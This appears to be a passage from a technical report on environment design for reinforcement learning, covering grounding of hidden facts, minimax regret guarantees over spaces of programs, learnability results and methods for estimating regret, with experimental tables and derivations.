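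After 200 million steps, domain randomization had levelled off at a return of about 1.0. PLR did even worse, because the share of levels in which the apple was correct swung so widely that the better choice kept changing. When the researchers fixed that share at 70% and let PLR control the rooms, the student solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana consistently. Fixing the share helped less when the real share was further from 10/13, where both fruits are equally good, because PLR then had to distort the frequencies more to change which fruit was better. Shifting curricula are still a research problem, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) studies whether methods that stabilize learning also help students adapt as the levels change.

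In the driving experiment, students trained for five million steps and then drove longer, more complicated Formula 1 tracks. They couldn't see the ice, and they couldn't brake or accelerate on it.

| Icy tiles in the test | Domain randomization | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real distribution, about 6% on average | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
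| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the real distribution, naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR. SAMPLR did better on icier tracks, and the difference was statistically significant at ice rates of 40% and above, although no method drove well at 60% or 80%. Domain randomization sampled directly from the real distribution but was less robust than SAMPLR, so the case for matching the environments an agent will meet is not simply a case for sampling from them.

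PLR showed drivers less ice in training than domain randomization did. Jiang and colleagues think this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns, and regret scales with return. One might have expected the opposite, with too much ice making the drivers overcautious, so it would be hard to compensate for a bias like this by guessing its direction.

These results are also close to a best case, because SAMPLR had an exact formula for the probability of ice and a perfect second simulator. Training took 42 hours instead of 24.

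### Generating levels from a real sample

SAMPLR requires the distribution of hidden facts, but a designer may have only a sample of real levels. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) started with 512 mazes in which green moss was more common near the goal and orange lava more common far from it. The student could see only nearby squares, so it did best by following the moss.

Students trained only on the 512 mazes, sampled uniformly, overfitted, solving 99% of those mazes but only 77% of new ones from the same source. DRED (data-regularised environment design) adds generated mazes that resemble the real ones. It trains a neural network to compress each maze into a list of numbers and rebuild it, then blends the numbers from pairs of real mazes to make new ones. It limits the share of generated mazes early in training, when any that break the pattern of the real ones do the most harm.

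| Share of levels solved | New levels | Edge cases | Levels nine times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 95% | 87% | 46% |
| DRED with random edits instead of the network | 89% | 80% | 34% |
| PLR on the 512 levels | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Domain randomization | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| ACCEL | 36% | 31% | 6% |

The edge cases had much less moss than the real sample, and half of them also had more lava. DRED's results on these cases suggest that staying close to real data can still prepare a student for rare situations that follow the same rules.

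ACCEL's students learned a different task from the one in the real levels. Their average score on the 512 real levels was 0.27, which was 0.66 lower than their average on the levels ACCEL had chosen for them. Starting ACCEL with the real levels raised its success rate on new levels only to 57%, because its random edits soon moved training away from the levels it started with.

Garcin and colleagues designed this task to expose such shifts. Their random generator left out the link between moss and the goal, but it also placed walls without the structure of the real mazes, so the lack of that link may not explain the whole difference. Following moss would also fail if the pattern reversed. Whether it counts as good judgement or a proxy goal depends on which levels the student will meet.

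### Grounding a program

A language model that writes a level often sets the probabilities in it too. In DiCode, for example, the generated program includes the distribution of starting states. To ground such a level, researchers have to identify the code that sets the hidden facts, find a source for their real frequencies, and redraw the facts partway through an episode without contradicting what the student has seen.

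*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to design a simulator's structure and an algorithm to fit its numbers to recorded data. For a hospital simulator, the language model might propose modules for arrivals, beds and discharges. The algorithm then fits the rates and reports errors in the simulation to the model, for instance that it overestimates intensive-care occupancy at weekends. The model revises the structure and the process repeats. Fitting numbers to data in this way could also supply the frequencies that grounding needs. But any estimate of uncertainty in the fitted numbers assumes that the structure is correct, and the language model may have left out something important.

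*LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write the distribution of hidden starting states, based on ten human demonstrations. In one test, a robot searched for an apple that was always on one of three cabinets. The model wrote a program that reflected this pattern, and the robot searched more efficiently than when it assumed the apple could be anywhere.

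Their method scores a program by its coverage, the share of recorded events to which it gives a probability above zero, which is a poor test of whether the program has the right frequencies. If the records contain both positions of the hidden switch, a program that turns it on 50% of the time has the same perfect coverage as one that turns it on 90% of the time. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that coverage favours overly broad distributions. Ten demonstrations are also too few to estimate frequencies. If the switch is off 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance that all ten show it on. Somebody also has to discover the hidden facts afterwards, which was easy with the apple because each successful search revealed its location.

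A program can redraw hidden facts during an episode with the particle filter that Curtis and colleagues used. The filter keeps many possible hidden states and drops those that conflict with each new observation. Curtis and colleagues warn that it doesn't scale well to very large state spaces, such as that of a program with a large database.

For language-model agents, the hidden fact is often what the user wants. *EnvFactory* (2026) notes that real requests are often short and leave much unsaid. If generated customers who ask for a hotel nearly always want the cheapest one, an agent may learn to book it without asking. Several recent systems build environments from real evidence. *Terrarium* (2026) combines web searches with recordings of an agent using a real application. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses a language model to simulate an unavailable system from records of past interactions.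 Agents' actions in this simulation were valid in the real system more often than their actions in simpler language-model simulators. This is evidence that the simulation responds realistically, but not that situations arise in it as often as they do in real use.

Training environments don't always need to closely resemble the ones an agent will meet. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents in fictional worlds that shared no facts with real benchmarks, and the agents' skills transferred to real searches. Training on real Wikipedia articles worked better on benchmarks based on Wikipedia, but it preserved or widened the gap between an agent's results on real-world questions and on matching synthetic questions. Training in fictional worlds closed that gap. One explanation is that a general search procedure depends little on which facts are common, and that agents in fictional worlds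 can't rely on memorized facts.

### If nobody knows the distribution

Designers rarely know how people will use a system, and their records may lack the rare cases that matter most. Holt and colleagues list extreme disruptions among the events that observational data seldom cover. Jiang and colleagues warn that an estimate of the real distribution can be biased, for example about user demographics, and the student will then inherit that bias.

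Their method reduces the problem because only the facts the agent cannot observe need grounding. If the mouse can see the cheese, the curriculum can move it out of the corner in as many levels as needed. Matching every feature of use instead could make the levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one so rare that the proxy goal survives, as the expected-value theorem shows. A rough estimate of the hidden facts may also be enough. In the two-box maze, any estimate above two thirds leads to the same choice.

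The reply is weaker when the student can see very little. For a mouse with a five-by-five view, the cheese's position is hidden for much of the episode. If the cheese is in the corner 99.9% of the time, a well-grounded mouse should usually look there first, just as a corner-seeking mouse would. The two should behave differently once they find the corner empty, and a curriculum can provide extra practice from that point without changing the odds at the start. But the curriculum needs some mazes in which the corner is empty. Jiang and colleagues assume that training includes every setting that can occur in use. Their correction can't add a setting that the generator never writes.

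## Do regret guarantees hold over an unbounded space of programs?

The minimax regret theorem covers every distribution over Θ, even if the generator rarely writes a particular level. If Θ contained every program that could serve as a student's environment, low worst-case regret would seem to guarantee good performance in any environment anyone could code.

Dennis et al. assume finite sets of levels in their proofs, as do the later proofs by Beukman et al. and Abdel Sadek et al. Extending the guarantee to all programs raises four questions: whether a minimax regret policy exists, whether its guarantee rules anything out, whether a student could learn it, and what a designer can do if the answer to any of these is no.

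### Whether a minimax regret policy exists

Existence is the easiest part to prove. The argument below was derived for this report rather than taken from a paper, but every step is standard. It assumes that the student has finitely many actions and observations, that episodes have a fixed maximum number of steps, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It assumes nothing about the number of programs.

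A small student with two observations, two actions and two steps makes its first choice after one of 2 observations and its second after one of 8 histories (first observation, first action, second observation). Ten probabilities therefore describe its policy completely, and each policy is a point in a ten-dimensional cube. A larger student needs more probabilities, but still finitely many, so the set of its policies is also compact, which here means bounded and including its boundary.

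Now fix one program θ. The student's expected return is a sum of products of those probabilities with numbers that the program fixes, so a small change in the policy changes the return only slightly. The best achievable return in θ is a constant, so regret is continuous in the policy too. The worst-case regret over all programs is

R(π) = sup over θ in Θ of Regret(π, θ)

where the supremum (sup) is the smallest number that no program's regret exceeds. Let m be the lowest value that R can approach, and take a sequence of policies whose worst-case regret falls towards m. Because the set is compact, some of these policies close in on a limit policy π*. In any single program, the regret of π* is the limit of their regrets, so it can't exceed m. This holds in every program, so R(π*) = m, and π* is a minimax regret policy.

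Without the condition on actions, there may be no best policy. For example, if a student could name any positive whole number n and received a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger number would always score higher. Language-model agents act by writing text, but a finite vocabulary and a limit on output length keep the number of possible actions finite.

### A best policy without a worst level

A worst level may not exist, though. Suppose a student can pull one of two identical-looking levers. In program n, the left lever gives a reward of 1 − 1/n and the right lever gives nothing, and a mirror-image program swaps them. A student that pulls each lever half the time has a regret of (1 − 1/n)/2 in both programs. Its worst-case regret is 1/2, the lowest any student can achieve, but no program reaches 1/2 because regret keeps rising towards it as n grows.

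The adversary therefore has no best reply, and the game has no exact Nash equilibrium, which the guarantees for PAIRED, PLR and ACCEL all assume. The lack of an exact equilibrium matters little, since an adversary that picks at random between program 1,000 and its mirror image comes within 0.0005 of the supremum.

The main theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues barely relies on the set of levels being finite. Its proof needs two facts, neither of which depends on the number of levels: a student's regret on the deployment distribution is no higher than on the worst distribution, and a student that sees the whole level can reach zero regret on any distribution.

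They note that only one of their results does rely on finiteness, and it converts between three definitions of "approximately minimax regret". Under the definition in the main theorem, the student comes within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. Another requires the student and the adversary each to play nearly the best reply to the other. The remaining definition fixes an adversary that answers each policy with a nearly worst distribution. For infinite sets, they loosen the conversions that involve equilibria by the minimax gap:

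Δ = min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ) − max over Λ of min over π of G(π; Λ)

The gap is the adversary's advantage from choosing its levels after it sees the policy instead of before.

In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) proved that a gap of this kind is zero whenever the learner has finitely many actions, whatever the observations or the adversary's options. They write each policy as a random mixture of deterministic policies and show that the set of mixtures is compact. Sion's minimax theorem then lets them swap the order of the two players. The adversary needs to mix only finitely many options at a time.

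In their setting, the adversary fixes all outcomes in advance, and regret compares the learner with the best single action repeated throughout. A short argument, derived here, extends the result to programs that react to the student. Under the assumptions above, a student has finitely many deterministic policies (2¹⁰, or 1,024, for the tiny student), and expected regret is linear in the mixture. Approximate equilibria therefore exist at every positive tolerance, even when Θ contains all programs.

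### A hundred identical levers

A minimax regret policy is of little use if its worst-case regret is close to the highest possible. The following example, also derived here, shows how easily that happens.

A mouse enters a room with K identical levers. It may pull one, and exactly one of them releases cheese worth 1. There are K programs, one for each winning lever, and they look the same until the pull. If the mouse pulls lever i with probability pᵢ, its regret in program i is 1 − pᵢ. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no larger than 1/K, and

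worst-case regret ≥ 1 − 1/K

A mouse that picks a lever at random achieves exactly this. With 100 levers, the minimum is 0.99.

Suppose Θ contains both these 100 rooms and the mazes in which the mouse can see everything, and all returns are between 0 and 1. No policy can have a regret above 1, so with a tolerance ε of 0.01, every policy counts as approximately optimal. This includes a policy under which the mouse never pulls a lever, and one under which it ignores the cheese in every maze.

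A corner-seeking mouse may not need the tolerance. With γ = 0.9 and the cheese at least two moves away, a mouse's regret in any maze is at most 0.9. A mouse that pulls levers at random and runs to the corner in every maze then follows an exact minimax regret policy.

The appendix on partial observability by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explains what has gone wrong. They show that expected regret on a distribution Λ has two parts:

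G(π; Λ) = [max over π′ of V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ)] + min over π′ of G(π′; Λ)

The part in brackets is the return the student could still gain on Λ, and the last term is the irreducible regret. If every lever wins equally often, a mouse that picks at random can't improve its expected return, so all 0.99 of its regret is irreducible.

The bound on lost return is ε + g. If all the mazes in deployment are visible, the irreducible regret is zero and the gap g is 0.99, so the mouse may lose almost everything. The bound can also be exact. If lever 7 wins 90% of the time in deployment, a mouse that always pulls it has a regret of 0.1, so g is 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89. The mouse that picks at random earns 0.01 instead of 0.9, a loss of exactly 0.89.

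A space of programs contains far larger versions of this room. A program can show a blank screen whatever the student does, then give a reward of 1 at the end only if the student's moves match a stored sequence, like a combination lock. With four possible moves at each of 128 steps, there are 4¹²⁸ sequences, or about 10⁷⁷, and one program for each. Ignoring discounting, the lowest worst-case regret a student can achieve is then about 1 − 10⁻⁷⁷.

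A student that moves at random has a 1 in 4¹²⁸ chance of making the same moves as the best policy for any given program, so it gets at least that share of the best return. No policy can guarantee a larger share, so random movement is an exact minimax regret policy over the set of all programs with returns between 0 and 1. If programs may also display an ordinary maze and then reward an arbitrary sequence of moves, the same counting argument applies to every screen the student could see. Random movement is then the only exact minimax regret policy, even when the cheese is visible.

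Regret can still be useful for choosing levels. It worked well in the mouse experiments, where the mouse could see the whole maze. But adding programs to Θ can raise the lowest achievable worst-case regret, never lower it, so enlarging Θ can weaken the guarantee for the mazes it already contained.

### More pulls, or a student that reads the code

If the mouse can pull m different levers, its chances of finding the cheese in the K programs add up to at most m, so the lowest worst-case regret falls to 1 − m/K. With 100 levers, that is 0.5 for 50 pulls and zero for 100 pulls, at which point the theorem's full guarantee applies again.

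Discounting makes a delayed reward worth less. With γ = 0.99 per pull, a mouse that tries all 100 levers in random order has a regret of about 0.37, because a mouse that knew the right lever would have earned 1 immediately. Extra attempts also help little with longer locks. In 128 steps, a student can try only twelve of the roughly one million ten-move sequences.

If the student can read the level's code, the 100 rooms no longer look alike, because each program specifies its winning lever. The irreducible regret is then zero, and g disappears. This is the setting of the main theorem. A zero-regret policy exists even over infinitely many programs, since it can follow a different optimal policy for each one.

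However, a student may be able to read a program and still not know what it does. A program can store only a scrambled version of its winning sequence, as websites do with passwords, and check each attempt by scrambling it in the same way. The code still determines the answer, but a student might have to try every sequence to find it. Without a limit on run time, Θ also includes programs that give reward only if some other computation eventually stops, and no algorithm can predict in every case whether a computation will stop.

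The student's regret on locks would still be close to 1 if we compared it only with policies that a network of its size can carry out, which might seem fairer. The appendix by Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows this comparison because it defines regret relative to any chosen subset Φ of policies. But for every winning sequence, a very simple policy plays exactly that sequence whatever it observes, and any reasonable Φ would include that policy.

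### Learning in an unknown program

Researchers studied learning in arbitrary environments well before environment design. In that earlier work, an agent enters one unknown environment from a known class and stays there without resets. Environment design instead gives the student millions of fresh attempts in levels that the designer controls. The results below therefore apply most directly to a trained student that meets an unfamiliar program and has to work out what to do.

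Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, count the steps at which an agent's expected future return is more than ε below the best achievable. Their algorithm, MERL, keeps a list of candidate environments. It looks for the two candidates and the policy whose predicted returns differ most, and follows that policy for a while. It removes a candidate once its predictions have been wrong by too much. When the remaining candidates nearly agree about the value of every policy under consideration, MERL stops exploring and exploits what it knows. For N candidates, the number of suboptimal steps is, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability, at most proportional to

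N / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

For some classes, no algorithm can do much better. Their example of a hard class resembles the lever room, with N actions and a different best action in each environment, so ruling out one candidate reveals little about the others.

An infinite class can still be learnable if it is compact. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in a policy's value between them, over all policies and histories. If N balls of radius ε cover the whole class, a variant of MERL achieves a similar bound using that N. For example, if a lever's single payoff can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible environments, but ten balls of radius 0.05 cover them.

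Combination locks have no such cover. Just before the last move of one lock's sequence, the correct move is worth 1 in that lock and nothing in a lock with a different sequence. Any two locks are therefore a distance of 1 apart, and if sequences can be arbitrarily long, covering the infinitely many locks takes infinitely many small balls. The application to locks is derived here, but Lattimore and colleagues published the general result. They state that no agent has a finite bound for certain non-compact classes, such as the class of all computable environments.

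Limiting program length makes N finite but still large, with about 10²⁴¹ possible programs of up to 100 bytes, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to N. This bound could be far too pessimistic for programs with shared structure. For finite Markov decision processes, covering the class gives a bound that grows exponentially with the number of states, but Lattimore and colleagues point out that the true dependence is at most quadratic. What an agent learns about one state rules out many environments at once. Programs that people or language models write also share regularities, such as keys usually opening doors, so a student may need far less experience than the general bound implies.

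### Optimal in the end

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) sets a lower standard, requiring the agent to eventually behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, with no limit on how long that takes. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its value converges to the best achievable. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds only on average over time, so it may keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rarer.

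They prove that no agent meets the strong standard under any computable discount function. In one environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, so an agent that becomes optimal there must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment gives this agent the same experience, but choosing "down" enough times in a row would unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never does this, so its value stays at 1/2 or below when at least 3/4 is available.

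A computable agent that doesn't randomize can't meet the weak standard either. The proof constructs an environment that runs a copy of the agent's policy and gives a reward of 1 for any action except the one the policy picks. A trained network without randomness is a computable policy, so in principle a generator could write this environment by including the network's weights in the program. With the usual geometric discounting, a weakly optimal agent exists but is not computable. Lattimore and Hutter show that no weakly optimal agent exists, computable or not, for a discount function that makes the agent look further ahead as time passes.

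Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, obtained positive results by restricting the class. Their agent assumes that it is in whichever remaining environment offers the highest return, and follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. In a room with 100 levers and unlimited pulls, this agent tries one lever after another and finds the right one after at most 99 failures. For a finite class M of deterministic environments, the number of steps on which the agent is more than ε short of optimal is at most

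|M| × log(ε(1 − γ)) / (γ − 1)

With 100 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,600 steps. Sunehag and Hutter also prove eventual near-optimality for finite stochastic classes and extend their results to compact classes.

Eventual optimality permits some bad outcomes. If an agent falls into a trap that no policy can escape, it counts as optimal from then on, because no policy would do better. Lattimore and Hutter think this problem is probably unavoidable for agents that must learn without resets. A student in training restarts after each episode, so a trap ruins only one attempt, but it has no such protection once deployed.

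### Averages over all programs

If the worst case over all programs is hopeless, a designer could use an average that gives more weight to simpler programs. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this. It starts with a prior that assigns initial probabilities to all computable environments, updates those probabilities with experience, and maximizes expected reward.

Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior can make such an agent misbehave drastically. He concluded that two leading measures of its optimality, which depend on the prior, are "entirely subjective". In the lever room, a prior that favours programs in which lever 7 wins makes pulling lever 7 the best choice. Preferring short programs doesn't determine which lever the prior should favour, because a program's length depends on the programming language.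 A worse prior might put most of its weight on programs that never give reward again once the agent does anything except stand still. An agent with that prior would stand still and never collect the evidence that the prior was wrong.

Leike also found that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Intuitively, for any policy, some program rewards exactly what that policy does. Pareto optimality therefore rules out no policy over this class, just as approximate minimax regret rules out none once Θ contains enough levers.

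Some Bayesian methods have guarantees that don't depend on the prior in this way. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, follows the best policy for it for a while, then draws again. Leike proved that its value converges to the optimum in stochastic environments from a known countable class. This doesn't contradict Lattimore and Hutter's negative results, because their theorem covers only deterministic policies. But convergence alone doesn't limit how long learning takes, and a student with 128 steps per episode may need such a limit.

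### Restricting or refining the guarantee

The table applies six repairs to the set that contains the visible mazes and the 100 lever rooms, with one pull and a tolerance of 0.01. Beukman and colleagues proposed the refinement in the last row. The entries for this set are this report's own derivations.

| Repair | Lowest worst-case regret | Guarantee in visible mazes | What the designer gives up |
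|---|---|---|---|
| Limit program length | 0.99 | None | Long programs |
| Limit run time | 0.99 | None | Slow programs |
| Keep only solvable levels | 0.99 | None | Impossible levels |
| Keep only levels the student can tell apart | 0 | Within 0.01 of the best return | Levels with hidden facts that matter |
| Draw the winning lever at random inside one program | 0 | Within 0.01 of the best return | Protection against wrong odds |
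| Refine minimax regret | 0.99 | Best return, if the student solves every game exactly | Any practical way to finish the procedure |

Limiting program length makes Θ finite, as the finite proofs require. If the student's options are also finite, a worst level and an exact equilibrium exist. Limiting run time ensures that every program stops. It also excludes the environment that runs a copy of the student, if running the student takes longer than the limit. Neither limit helps much with hidden facts, because locks are short programs that run quickly. A winning sequence of 128 moves takes up only 32 bytes.

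Every lever room is solvable, but no single policy solves them all, so keeping only solvable levels doesn't help. Dennis and colleagues' theorem about success wherever success is possible explicitly assumes that such a policy exists, and therefore doesn't apply to the lever rooms.

Designers lose nothing by merging programs that give the student the same observations and rewards for every sequence of actions. For the tiny student with two observations, two actions and two steps, deterministic programs with rewards of 0 or 1 have only 512 distinct behaviours, however many programs there are. But no two locks can be merged, since they respond differently to some sequence of actions.

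The lowest worst-case regret can be zero only if levels differ in ways the student can see before it must choose. A label on the winning lever would be enough. The theorem then holds in full, but only for deployments where no important facts are hidden from the student. This excludes a mouse that sees only the nearest squares and an assistant that doesn't know what its user wants.

Alternatively, the designer can replace the 100 programs with one that draws the winning lever at random. The best policy now succeeds only 1% of the time, so a mouse that pulls any lever has zero regret, and the theorem's guarantee covers the visible mazes again. This approach uses regret for what the student can see and a distribution for what it can't, much as Jiang and colleagues' grounding does. Like grounding, it depends on the designer choosing the right odds. The designer must also ban programs that fix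 the lever in advance, because a regret-maximizing adversary would choose them again.

Beukman and colleagues keep all the levels and change the objective. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the student but have the goal at opposite ends of the crossbar. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and missing it gives −1, so a student that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1 that it can't reduce. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. A perfect adversary therefore shows each T-maze half the time and never shows an ordinary maze, so learning stalls, which Beukman and colleagues call regret stagnation.

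The solution is a series of games. For the lever set, the first game ends with the adversary using all 100 rooms equally and the mouse pulling levers at random. The procedure then fixes the mouse's behaviour in every situation that can arise in those rooms, and removes the rooms from the adversary's options. In the next game only mazes remain, and the mouse can bring its worst regret there to zero by going to the cheese, but not by going to the corner.

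Beukman and colleagues prove that every round preserves the overall worst-case bound and the student's regret in levels from earlier rounds. The worst regret in the remaining levels cannot rise. They call the final policy Bayesian level-perfect, and their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), produces such a policy if it converges.

The procedure ends only when the adversaries have used every level. Beukman and colleagues describe this as infeasible in practice, even for the finite sets their proofs cover. With infinitely many programs, the first game may have no exact equilibrium, as in the example with payoffs of 1 − 1/n, and then the procedure can't begin. Even if it can begin, it never ends if each round uses finitely many programs.

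Fixing behaviour early can also do harm. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that later rounds may not find the best policy for the remaining levels, because the student has to keep its earlier behaviour wherever the situations overlap. If Θ includes locks that look like ordinary mazes, the first game can leave the student moving at random in the ordinary mazes too, and later rounds can't correct it. The refinement can therefore protect performance in ordinary mazes only after someone removes the programs whose rewards contradict what they display.

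## Can regret be measured in an environment nobody has solved?

Even if someone removed every misleading program from Θ, an algorithm that selects levels by regret would still need a regret estimate for each remaining level. Running the student gives an estimate of its return. But nobody knows the best achievable return on a level that a language model has just written, so practical methods use a substitute.

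### How a useful level gets dropped

Suppose the generator writes a maze with a crumb beside the entrance, worth 0.3, and cheese behind a gate, worth 1.0. The episode ends when the mouse eats either one, and there is no discounting. A lever opens the gate, but the mouse has never learned to use levers, so it eats the crumb every time. If an algorithm treats the highest return it has seen in this maze as the best possible one, it gets the regret badly wrong:

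true regret = 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7

estimated regret = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0

A replay method such as PLR keeps the levels with the highest regret estimates, so it drops this maze. The mouse then gets no more attempts, and no chance to pull the lever by accident, which would correct the estimate.

Researchers have tried several substitutes for the best achievable return:

| Substitute | Estimated regret | Extra cost | Usual error | Estimate in the crumb maze |
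|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second agent | Its best return − student's average return | Training and running another agent | Too low if both agents lack the same skill | 0 if it also eats the crumb |
| Best return seen | Highest return so far − student's predicted return | Almost none | Too low until the student finds a good solution | 0 |
| Value-prediction error | Average amount by which outcomes beat the student's predictions | Almost none | Either direction | 0 once the mouse predicts 0.3 |
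| Exact solver | Calculated maximum − student's return | A solver for each kind of level | Only noise in the student's return | 0.7 |
| Hint | Return with a hint − return without it | Extra attempts | Too low if the hint is poor | 0.7 with a perfect hint |

Underestimates weaken the regret guarantee the most, because its bound on lost return grows by the amount the adversary falls short of the worst regret. If the mouse has mastered everything except the crumb maze, an adversary that scores this maze at zero falls short by 0.7. The mouse could then keep eating crumbs indefinitely and still satisfy the bound.

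### A second agent that can't use the key either

PAIRED measures the student against an antagonist that learns alongside it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* tested this in mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the student can walk around the door and ignore the key. The door blocks the way to the goal in only a small share of them, but it does so in all the hand-designed test mazes.

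PAIRED did about as well as domain randomization in ordinary mazes but extremely poorly in the key tests. The researchers say this is because the antagonist trains on the same mazes as the student, so it probably can't use the key either. If both agents fail, the estimated regret is zero, and the adversary gets no reward for building a maze that needs the key. This explanation fits the poor results, but the paper doesn't report how many such mazes PAIRED built.

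A more capable antagonist would avoid the problem. When the student is a small language model, a larger one could be the antagonist, but a laboratory training its strongest model has no stronger model to use.

The estimate can also be too high, because PAIRED takes the antagonist's best attempt. In the maze with two closed doors and randomly placed cheese, no policy can succeed more than half the time. But over several attempts, an antagonist will almost certainly succeed at least once. The estimated regret is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, even though the true regret is zero.

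Even an accurate comparison can lead to bad training. In the car-racing game that Mediratta and colleagues studied, the adversary and the antagonist both received more reward as the protagonist fell further behind, so they were in effect colluding against it. The antagonist drove the adversary's tracks well, so the protagonist's regret was real, and a better estimate would not have solved the problem.

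The second agent also makes training much slower. On the key mazes, PAIRED took about 23.5 hours per run, compared with just under 7 for PLR and under 6 for ACCEL.

### Why Keys and Chests defeated the cheap estimate

Using the student's own best return as an estimate of the maximum takes almost no extra computation. But in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment, ACCEL performed worse than domain randomization with this estimate, while using the exact maximum made it robust.

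Estimating regret from the mouse's own best return probably worked better in the cheese mazes because of how they are rewarded. Every successful route there earns close to the maximum, so one lucky success gives almost exactly the best possible return. In Keys and Chests, the return depends on how many chests the mouse opens and how soon. A mouse that hoards keys still opens some chests, but even its best attempt is limited by the hoarding. Comparing the mouse with its own best attempt therefore doesn't show how much return it loses by hoarding.

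An exact solver avoids this, but the work grows quickly. On a 13-by-13 grid, a solver that only has to find cheese considers at most 169 positions. With 3 keys and 10 chests, each either untouched or used, there can be 169 × 2¹³ situations, or about 1.4 million, and each additional object doubles that number. Someone also has to write the solver and give it the rules in a form it can search. That is practical for one family of grid worlds, but not for thousands of programs that each have their own rules and a database.

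### Estimates from the student's predictions

The other cheap estimate, positive value loss, uses the errors in the student's predictions. Let V(s) be the return the student predicts from state s. The surprise at step k is

δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

At each step of an episode, the algorithm adds up the current and future surprises, giving less weight to later ones, and replaces a negative total with zero. The score is the average of these totals. It is high when the student does better than it predicted, which is an odd way to look for difficult levels because a hard level is more likely to make the student do worse than it predicted.

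The researchers behind *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* designed a score for disappointments, called Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA). It looks for the most promising point along the student's path. For example, the mouse in the crumb maze might predict 0.3 at the start, step on the lever by accident, see the gate open and now predict 0.8. It then wanders back and eats the crumb. If its predictions are correct, a policy that pulls the lever and then acts as the mouse normally would can earn 0.8 on average. The regret is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Without discounting, and in a level with no randomness, the general bound is

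regret ≥ highest value along the path of [reward so far + V(s)] − V(start)

The student's actual predictions may be too optimistic, which would break the bound. MNA reduces this risk by giving more weight to comparisons over a few steps than to those over a whole episode, and averages the result over all steps. Optimistic predictions could still give an impossible level a high score, so the researchers set the score to zero if the student has never solved the level. Like DeepSeek's filter, this rule excludes solvable levels that the student always fails.

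The paper also introduces DEGen (Dynamic Environment Generation), in which a learned generator builds the maze while the student explores it. Before each of the student's moves, the generator fills in any blank squares that have come into view. The algorithm can then reward the generator for each part of the maze separately, instead of once for a finished maze that the student may have seen only partly.

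The table gives the share of hand-designed test levels that students solved, averaged over eight training runs. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the student pushes boxes to their storage places.

| Method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that need the key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, best return seen | 83% | 29% | 36% |
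| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, best return seen | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, PLR's success rate rose from 3% to 84% when only the regret estimate changed. With a poor estimate, PLR did far worse than choosing levels at random.

In Sokoban, however, ACCEL did much better with the best return seen than with MNA. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, but many of the solvable ones are hard, and the researchers suspect that MNA helps most when hard levels are rare. A designer would therefore need to know something about the mix of levels before choosing an estimate. When a language model writes the programs, that mix may be unknown and may change during training.

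DEGen's main advantage appeared in larger key mazes. Students trained by DEGen on 21-by-21 grids solved 80% of the tests, while those trained by PLR and ACCEL with MNA solved 43% and 31%. Each DEGen run took about 26 hours, nearly four times as long as a PLR run. DEGen also requires knowing which part of the level produces each part of the student's view. This is easy to determine for squares on a grid but much harder for a program whose rules affect everything at once.

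The researchers also trained DEGen's generator to maximize the older estimates. Its students did no better than students trained by domain randomization, and usually did worse. PLR can only choose among the levels that a random generator produces, but a trained generator can learn to produce levels where the estimate is wrong. An estimate that is good enough for sorting levels may therefore be a bad reward for a language model that learns to write them.

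### Measuring learning instead of regret

*PACE* avoids the best achievable return by measuring how much a level changes the student. The algorithm runs the student in a new level, makes a trial update to its neural network, measures how far the network's weights moved, and discards the update. The score is

(1/α) × ‖w_new − w_old‖²

where w stands for the weights and α is the step size.

The score comes from an approximation. Let J be the student's expected return in the level. For a small update to the student's parameters w, J improves by roughly ∇J · (w_new − w_old), where the gradient ∇J is the direction in which J rises fastest. If the update follows that direction with step size α, then w_new − w_old = α∇J, and substituting this gives the score. The researchers present the derivation as motivation, because real training updates don't fit these assumptions exactly.

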